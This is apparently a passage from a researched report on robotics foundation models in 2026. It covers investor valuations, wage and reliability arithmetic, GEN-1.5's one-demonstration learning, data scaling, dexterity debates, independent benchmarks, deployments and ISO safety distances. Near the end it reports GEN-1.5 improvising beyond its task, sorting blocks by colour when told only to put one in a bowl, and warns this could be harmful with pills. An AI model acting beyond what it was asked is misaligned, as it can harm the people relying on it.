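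Activant Capital, another investment firm, thinks the investment case depends on whether robotic intelligence can "scale the same way that language models did". RoboJEPA improved predictably with more computation, which is some evidence that it can. But its researchers expect further progress to require more varied robot data, which is much harder to buy than graphics processors.

AsiaAI.FYI says instead that investors are leaving software because AI has made ordinary programs so easy to copy. A company with factories, vehicles or robots is harder to imitate. This argument is reasonable for Waymo or Apptronik but weaker for Physical Intelligence or FieldAI, which sell software. They need some other protection from imitators, such as data. InvestGame considers Medal's clips difficult to replicate, though Choi and colleagues' results suggest that a rival could use YouTube videos as a partial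 substitute.

A third argument is based on wages. Activant cites 380,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States, where 26% of manufacturing workers are over 55. In October, *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) worked through the example of Agility Robotics, which rents out a humanoid robot called Digit. Beer works for Alumni Ventures, which invests in robotics. In its own investor materials, Agility assumes a rent of about $8,500 a month and compares it with a worker who costs $30 an hour.

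At those prices, the robot has to work 283 hours a month to match the worker's cost. One eight-hour shift on each of 21 working days comes to 168 hours, at about $51 an hour. With two shifts a day, the robot would cost about $25 an hour. This comparison assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At half the speed, it would have to work 567 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, including nights and weekends, to break even.

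Beer makes the same point about speed and gives less weight to Agility's figures because the company published them while preparing to go public. Agility says the robot now costs $10 to $12 an hour to run, and that this could fall to $2 or $3 as production grows. If it does, Agility could charge far less and still make a profit. So the wage argument depends on robots becoming cheaper or faster, which better software could help with.

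A venture capital firm can make money even if most of its investments fail. Suppose General Intuition has a 5% chance of one day being worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value is $10 billion, so $6.2 billion is a good price, ignoring the years of waiting. If the chance is only 2%, the average is $4 billion and the price is too high. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance for a company this young, so reasonable investors can disagree about the price by billions of dollars.

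### Prices and revenue

Few of these companies have published any revenue. For General Intuition, the best available figure is de Witte's estimate of around $40 million for 2025, reported in IO+'s *Jeff Bezos invests in Dutch AI startup General Intuition* (2026). Most of it came from companies paying for early access to the model. However, de Witte made this estimate before the year ended, and the company only launched that October. In June 2026 it still had no publicly available product. *General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* also describes its commercial work as early.

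Skild reportedly reached about $30 million in annual recurring revenue within months of its commercial launch, according to Synaptic. Companies usually calculate this figure by projecting current subscriptions or contracts over a full year, so it isn't money already earned. Physical Intelligence has no revenue, and neither does Figure, a humanoid maker whose valuation Activant lists as $39 billion.

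Activant compares Figure with Fanuc, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, which has installed more than a million of them. Fanuc has annual revenue of about $5.5 billion, and its market value was about $36 billion, or 6.5 times its revenue. The last column of the table shows the revenue each start-up would need to justify its valuation at the same ratio.

| Company | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Revenue needed at Fanuc's ratio |
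|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc | $36B | $5.5B | 6.5 | – |
| General Intuition | $6.2B | About $40M (estimate for 2025) | 155 | $0.9B |
| Skild AI | Over $14B | About $30M | Over 460 | $2.1B |
| Physical Intelligence | About $20B (in talks) | None | – | $3.1B |
| Figure | $39B | None | – | $6.0B |

Fanuc is a mature company, and investors normally pay more for one that is growing quickly. But even if both startups doubled their revenue every year, General Intuition would need between four and five years to reach $0.9 billion, and Skild would need just over six to reach $2.1 billion. Investors who bought at today's valuations would then only have broken even, with no return for the risk.

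OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in 2025, according to IO+. By September, investors valued General Intuition at more than 12 times that offer. Either OpenAI's offer was very low, or most of General Intuition's value comes from what it has built since. De Witte said its models had moved to real robots much sooner than expected, but without published measurements, outsiders can't judge how much that progress is worth.

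Some people in the industry are worried about valuations too. Keay (2026) reported in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* that Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, warned that defence technology was becoming a bubble. Schimpf was speaking about military companies, but their funding is part of the $47.4 billion, and Anduril is valued at $61 billion. ION Analytics found that failures and slow deployment were already tempering investors' enthusiasm. Physical Intelligence conceded that "real-world robotic applications are not easy" while seeking its $20 billion valuation.

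O'Shei (2026), in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*, responded to Skriveris's comparison with language models. A person can reread a faulty summary from a chatbot, but a robot that misjudges friction on a warehouse conveyor can stop the whole line until someone intervenes. O'Shei argues that such interruptions can cost more than the robot saves in wages, and that funding is no evidence of reliability. O'Shei is a blogger and presents no new data, but software companies do mostly avoid this cost. A chatbot can also reach customers worldwide overnight, while each robot has to be built, delivered and repaired, which limits how fast revenue can grow even if the models work well.

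The technology could also succeed without making these particular companies valuable. NVIDIA already lets developers download and adapt Cosmos 3, and Runway does the same with Praxis-1. DeepSeek and Moonshot built their reputations partly on language models that anyone can download. If good robot models also become free, the companies that sell them may struggle to charge for them, and manufacturers and their customers may get most of the benefit.

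Agility should provide some of the first hard evidence. It planned to go public at a value of about $2.5 billion by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money to buy a business. By early December, its shares were trading on Nasdaq. Agility will now have to publish regular accounts, and the stock market will set its price every trading day. A private company's valuation can stay unchanged until it next raises money.

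## Is robotics having its ChatGPT moment?

Robotics is not yet having its ChatGPT moment. Robotics in 2026 looks more like language AI in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples but few people outside the industry used it. One company's robots can now attempt a short task after a single demonstration, and its models keep improving as it adds data. But with so little teaching, the robots fail too often for most paid work, and the robots that have been in commercial use the longest rely heavily on conventional engineering.

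The comparison with ChatGPT combines four claims: one model can do many tasks, more data brings steady gains, people can use the system without training, and it is reliable enough to pay for. All four were true of ChatGPT to some degree within months of its launch in November 2022. Robotics has made good progress on the first two and much less on the others.

### One model for many tasks

The best evidence comes from Generalist AI, which announced its GEN-1.5 model in August 2026, the same month as Mims's article. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person can teach a robot a task by doing it once with a pair of handheld grippers that record movements and sensor readings. The recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds and goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task with the objects in new positions. The model's parameters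 don't change, just as ChatGPT's don't when a user puts an example in a prompt.

The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets. A little fine-tuning raised this to 83%. The table compares these results with those of GEN-1, the company's April model.

| Model | New data for each task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About one hour of robot data | 99% |
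| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration, no training | 59% |

GEN-1's tasks were different, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each extra minute of data raises the success rate. But fifty demonstrations are much easier to collect when each takes six seconds.

GEN-1.5 can also improvise. Generalist fine-tuned it on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot swept with a banana when it was given one instead of the brush. When it was given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl, a movement the company couldn't find in its training data.

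Ted Xiao, who used to work on Google's Gemini Robotics, called learning from one demonstration a holy grail of robotics and said GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3, according to Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*. Generalist also compares GEN-1.5 to GPT-3. GPT-3 averaged about 45% on language tasks after one example and 65% after about 100. The robots were tested on unrelated tasks, so the scores don't show that they are ahead of GPT-3. GPT-3 came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so even by Generalist's analogy, robotics hasn't had its ChatGPT moment yet.

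The model only partly fits Mims's description. It is a large action model because it outputs actions, but its pretraining included no simulation data. In *Frontier Systems for the Physical World*, Hsu (2026) describes the earlier GEN-1 as neither a VLA nor a world-action model, because Generalist trained it from scratch on records of people handling objects.

Other developers are also trying to make one model do more. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July, is meant to control a robot's whole body, handle objects precisely and let robots work together, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

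General-purpose chatbot models don't yet make good robot controllers. In November, *Roboclock* (2026) reported tests of six models on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. The two best averaged about 54 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23.7. Speed was part of the problem. One task takes a person 2.1 seconds, and no model finished it within the time limit, which was four times as long.

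Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August that poor generalisation was the biggest bottleneck in the field. He meant that robots cope badly with objects, places and tasks outside their training. *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026), an article in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao (文汇报), adds that Unitree is building its own models to fix this. Generalist's GEN-1.5 is real progress on the problem, but the company concedes that the tasks are simple and that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

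### Gains from more data

RoboJEPA's error fell predictably as Meta used more computation, and Generalist has found a similar pattern for data. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, the company pretrained models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned them on the same 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced the error on all 16. The error followed the formula

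*L*(*D*) = (*D*ᶜ / *D*)^*α*

where *L* is the error in predicting the next action, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*ᶜ and *α* are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The value of *α* determines how expensive progress is. If it is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. If it is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much.

Unlike RoboJEPA's formula, this one has no minimum error, so it implies that enough data would reduce the error to almost nothing. That can't be quite right, because people rarely do a job the same way twice, so their movements can't be predicted perfectly. The gains also depended on model size, as models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

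Predicting the next action more accurately doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better, so Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots. Success rates rose with more pretraining in those tests too. In April, Generalist published results for three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
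| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence for pretraining, because both show results for the same type of model. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data, but Generalist had also improved its algorithms and let the robots learn from experience. The company chose the tasks, and says some others it tried fell short of 99%.

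### The 100,000-year data gap

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) quantified the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for *Science Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. A rough check gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 84,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep.

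The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset on the scale of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

Researchers have proposed several ways to close the gap. The table converts the amount of data from each into years of continuous recording. The YouTube figure is Goldberg's, and the games figure uses i-SCOOP's estimate of "hundreds of millions of hours". The simulation figure comes from Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He told NPR, in a story on GBH's site, that three hours of simulation could produce 100 days of data.

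| Source | Years of data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's recordings, April 2026 | 57 | Mostly of people, not robots |
| YouTube | 35,000 | No record of exact finger movements |
| Medal's game clips | Over 20,000 | No grip or force |
| Simulation | About 800 per year of computing | Inaccurate where things touch |

Video, games and simulation could provide close to 100,000 years of data or more, but Goldberg objects to their quality. A simulation error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, though World Labs' cable-plugging robots show that careful reconstruction can overcome this problem for some jobs.

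Generalist said in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company was then adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or about 59 years' worth per year. At that rate, it would reach Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years in about 17 centuries. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang still called data "the hardest problem" in June 2026.

But the estimate compares how much data exists, not how much a robot needs. GEN-1 learned to fold boxes reliably after pretraining on less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. Folding boxes is a much narrower task than holding a conversation about anything, though, so nobody knows yet how much data a robot with ChatGPT's range would need. In January 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still gave the data shortage as the main reason robotics had not advanced like chatbots.

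Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually. He recommends combining learned software with conventional engineering to get there sooner, so that robots are reliable enough to work now and can collect data while working. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years. He has a commercial interest in the approach, but those robots did produce useful data while earning money.

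### Can video teach dexterity?

More data won't help if it leaves out something essential. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks video leaves out touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

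A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A video of her hands would show where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip.

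The experiment also partly supports the other side, because she did light the match. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with full sensation. One reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was still very different from what factory work requires. He also gave the example of finding the right object in a bag without looking, which no camera can help with.

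The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that manage delicate contact. DreamZero works from camera images and joint positions, and did well at taking a hat off a mannequin. GEN-1.5 can handle zips and twist the lids off jars, which seems closer to what Brooks had in mind. But Generalist trains on more than video. Its recordings come from devices that people wear or hold, and Hsu says such data captures forces as well as movement.

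These results therefore don't refute Brooks's narrower claim, which was about plans by Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure to rely on ordinary video of people. But they suggest that robots can learn many useful tasks with far less touch information than a human hand provides. Brooks also predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American noted that Huang had called the wider problem "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

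### Use by people without training

ChatGPT's first users only had to open a browser and type a question. Generalist argues that if people can teach a robot by showing it what to do, "anyone" will be able to work with one. Demonstrating a task is easier than programming it, and the company's drag-and-drop interface lets a user choose which recordings to put in the model's memory. A user can also combine two recordings. After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out, the robot did both in order.

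But the user still needs a suitable robot, recording equipment and access to the model, which Generalist gave to selected partners when it released GEN-1. The company's results cover how well the robot learned but not how well newcomers taught it.

Much of the work behind a demonstration also goes unseen. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found that many papers don't report how researchers prepared the robot, how often people intervened or how the robot recovered after a failure. The published data requirements can be large. RoboCat, an earlier DeepMind model, needed 100 to 1,000 examples to adapt, and another system needed 400 recordings made by remote control for a single four-legged robot.

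Scott writes in *Robots Got a Base Model and a Ticker Symbol* that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, thinks home robots are "10-plus years" away. Agility sells to warehouses, so it has less reason than some rivals to promise a household robot soon.

### The arithmetic of reliability

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps sounds dependable, but most jobs have several steps. If any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is

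*P* = *p*ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of completing each one. For ten steps, 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, so the robot fails four times in ten. To complete the whole job 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%, at each step.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At GEN-1.5's one-demonstration rate of 59%, a robot would complete two tasks in a row only about 35% of the time.

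Recovery can change these figures considerably. If a robot fails at 5% of steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten of those failures, its effective success rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5% per step, which is what a ten-step job needs. A robot that can't recover would have to get 99.5% of steps right on the first try. This is why GEN-1's ability to set down a badly held washer and pick it up again matters commercially.

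Even a 99% success rate may not be enough in a factory. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds. At that pace, it would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail at about three. One worker could deal with those failures for several robots, but the robots couldn't run unattended.

Generalist also reports that GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks, folded 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts in long runs without human intervention. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about one chance in 70 million of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure, so GEN-1 must either have a higher success rate at packing blocks or be able to correct its own mistakes. The T-shirts are weaker evidence, since a robot with a 99% success rate would fold 86 without a failure 42% of the time.

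A company can also publish only its best run. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a fairer method. The robot works for a fixed period, usually an hour, and testers count every time somebody has to step in, every emergency stop, and every cycle that exceeds its time limit.

### Independent tests

Independent tests show worse results. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four publicly available policies on a Franka arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same robot by remote control. That figure penalizes failures by counting each item the robot lost as taking the full four minutes allowed.

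The remote operator was much faster with the same gripper, even though remote controls usually give the operator little or no sense of touch. So the lack of touch that Brooks describes probably explains only part of the gap on simple tasks like these.

The two best policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, were too close to tell which was better, although the project recorded nearly 1,000 runs in total. Most papers rely on far fewer runs. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 papers and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 runs per test, and that none gave a margin of error.

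RoboArena avoids some of these problems by spreading evaluation across laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) reports more than 600 paired tests of seven policies at seven universities and research institutions. Evaluators choose their own tasks, then compare two policies without knowing which is which.

In June 2026, Spirit v1.6, a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, took first place with a rating of 1,924, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and DreamZero had 1,763. If the ratings work as in chess, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead over Cosmos3-Nano-Policy means it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two, so neither VLAs nor policies built on world models had a decisive advantage.

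*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives further reasons for caution. Spirit's rating rested on few tests, and some volunteer evaluation teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Most tasks involved one arm picking things up and putting them down. The article also notes that older robot models, especially π0.5, stay competitive much longer than older chatbots do, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden breakthrough.

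RoboArena's ratings are also purely relative, so a policy can rank first and still be far too unreliable for a customer to buy.

### Robots at work

The table lists some of the longest or largest documented records. They range from commercial work over several years to developers' own tests.

| Robot or model | Record | How it is controlled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi's sorting machines | Over 100 million packages in four years | AI picks the grasp, conventional software moves the arm | Goldberg; GBH |
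| Agility's Digit | About 1,000 robots for warehouse customers | Language models for instructions, separate software for movement | Scott |
| π*0.6 | Hours of folding laundry, assembling boxes and making coffee | VLA improved by practice | Hsu |
| GEN-1 | More than an hour of sorting car parts into kits | Policy pretrained on data from people | Generalist |

Ambi has the strongest record. Its robots have handled 100 million packages in 22 years of robot time, which works out to about 520 an hour. Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour, and three drops would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. That is enough to be useful because people are there to pick up the dropped packages. But the robots only handle packages, and Goldberg joked that they wouldn't know what to do with a pile of clothes.

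Agility has more than $300 million in booked revenue over several years, according to Scott's newsletter, a weaker source. At the assumed rent of $8,500 a month per robot, that would pay for 1,000 robots for about three years, so the figure of 1,000 may include robots that customers have ordered but not yet received. Digit mainly moves heavy containers, which requires good balance but little dexterity.

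Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 is the closest of these to a general-purpose robot. It folded 50 types of garment that were new to it, in real homes. After learning from demonstrations, it practised on its own and received corrections from people. On the hardest tasks, this extra training more than doubled the work it completed and at least halved its failures.

*ROSA* (2026) reports that Figure has also put humanoids to work at BMW, where they handle sheet metal. It predicts that such robots will first do known tasks in factories, with people dealing with the exceptions. That would be a valuable business, but the robots would still be a long way from being able to do whatever anyone asks.

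None of the robots in the table is known to plan its movements with a world model. Their developers may use world models in training or testing, but so far most of the commercial evidence is for other methods.

### Physical mistakes and safety rules

Hsu points out that a robot, unlike a chatbot, can't take back a mistake such as a dropped beaker. As O'Shei warned, a few such failures can cost more than the robot saves. Suppose a robot saves 10 cents on every box it folds, but each failure costs $20 in lost time and damage. At 99% reliability, it saves $10 on 100 boxes and loses $20 to one failure. It breaks even at 99.5% reliability, or one failure in 200 boxes, and makes money only above that.

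Injuries matter far more than lost time. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because its motors can swing its legs with great force as it falls. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as large in every dimension is eight times as heavy and falls twice as far, so the fall itself releases about 16 times as much energy.

Current safety standards don't ask a learned policy to prove that it will never make a dangerous movement. Under ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, whoever installs a robot has to assess the risks of the whole installation. Emergency stops, speed limits and similar protections have to work reliably whatever the policy commands. Installers usually keep the learned policy out of these functions and let a simpler system stop the robot when somebody comes too close. The distance it needs is roughly

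*S* = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + margin

Here *v*ₚ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the system's reaction time, *t*ₛ is the time the robot takes to stop, and *d*ₛ is how far it moves while stopping. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop over 15 cm, the distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus the margin. The calculation is the same whether the robot is controlled by a hand-written program or a model with billions of parameters.

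This protects people from an arm bolted to the floor, but it doesn't make all of the policy's actions safe. Generalist warns that improvisation can be a liability, since a robot may do something useful that nobody asked for. GEN-1.5 sometimes sorted blocks by colour when its task was only to put one in a bowl. This was harmless, but the same behaviour could be harmful if the robot were handling a patient's pills. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) therefore includes worst-case tests, repeatability and fault tolerance among its criteria for industrial use.

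Cutting the power to a walking robot can also make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Johnson says, "You can't build your robot and then make it safe." In a 2025 reply to Brooks, a commenter who appears to work for Agility said that industrial standards still needed to expand to cover humanoids, and that this work was under way. Until then, the usual solution is to keep the robots in a work area away from people. The commenter expected a version that could safely leave that area within 24 months, but only in industrial settings.
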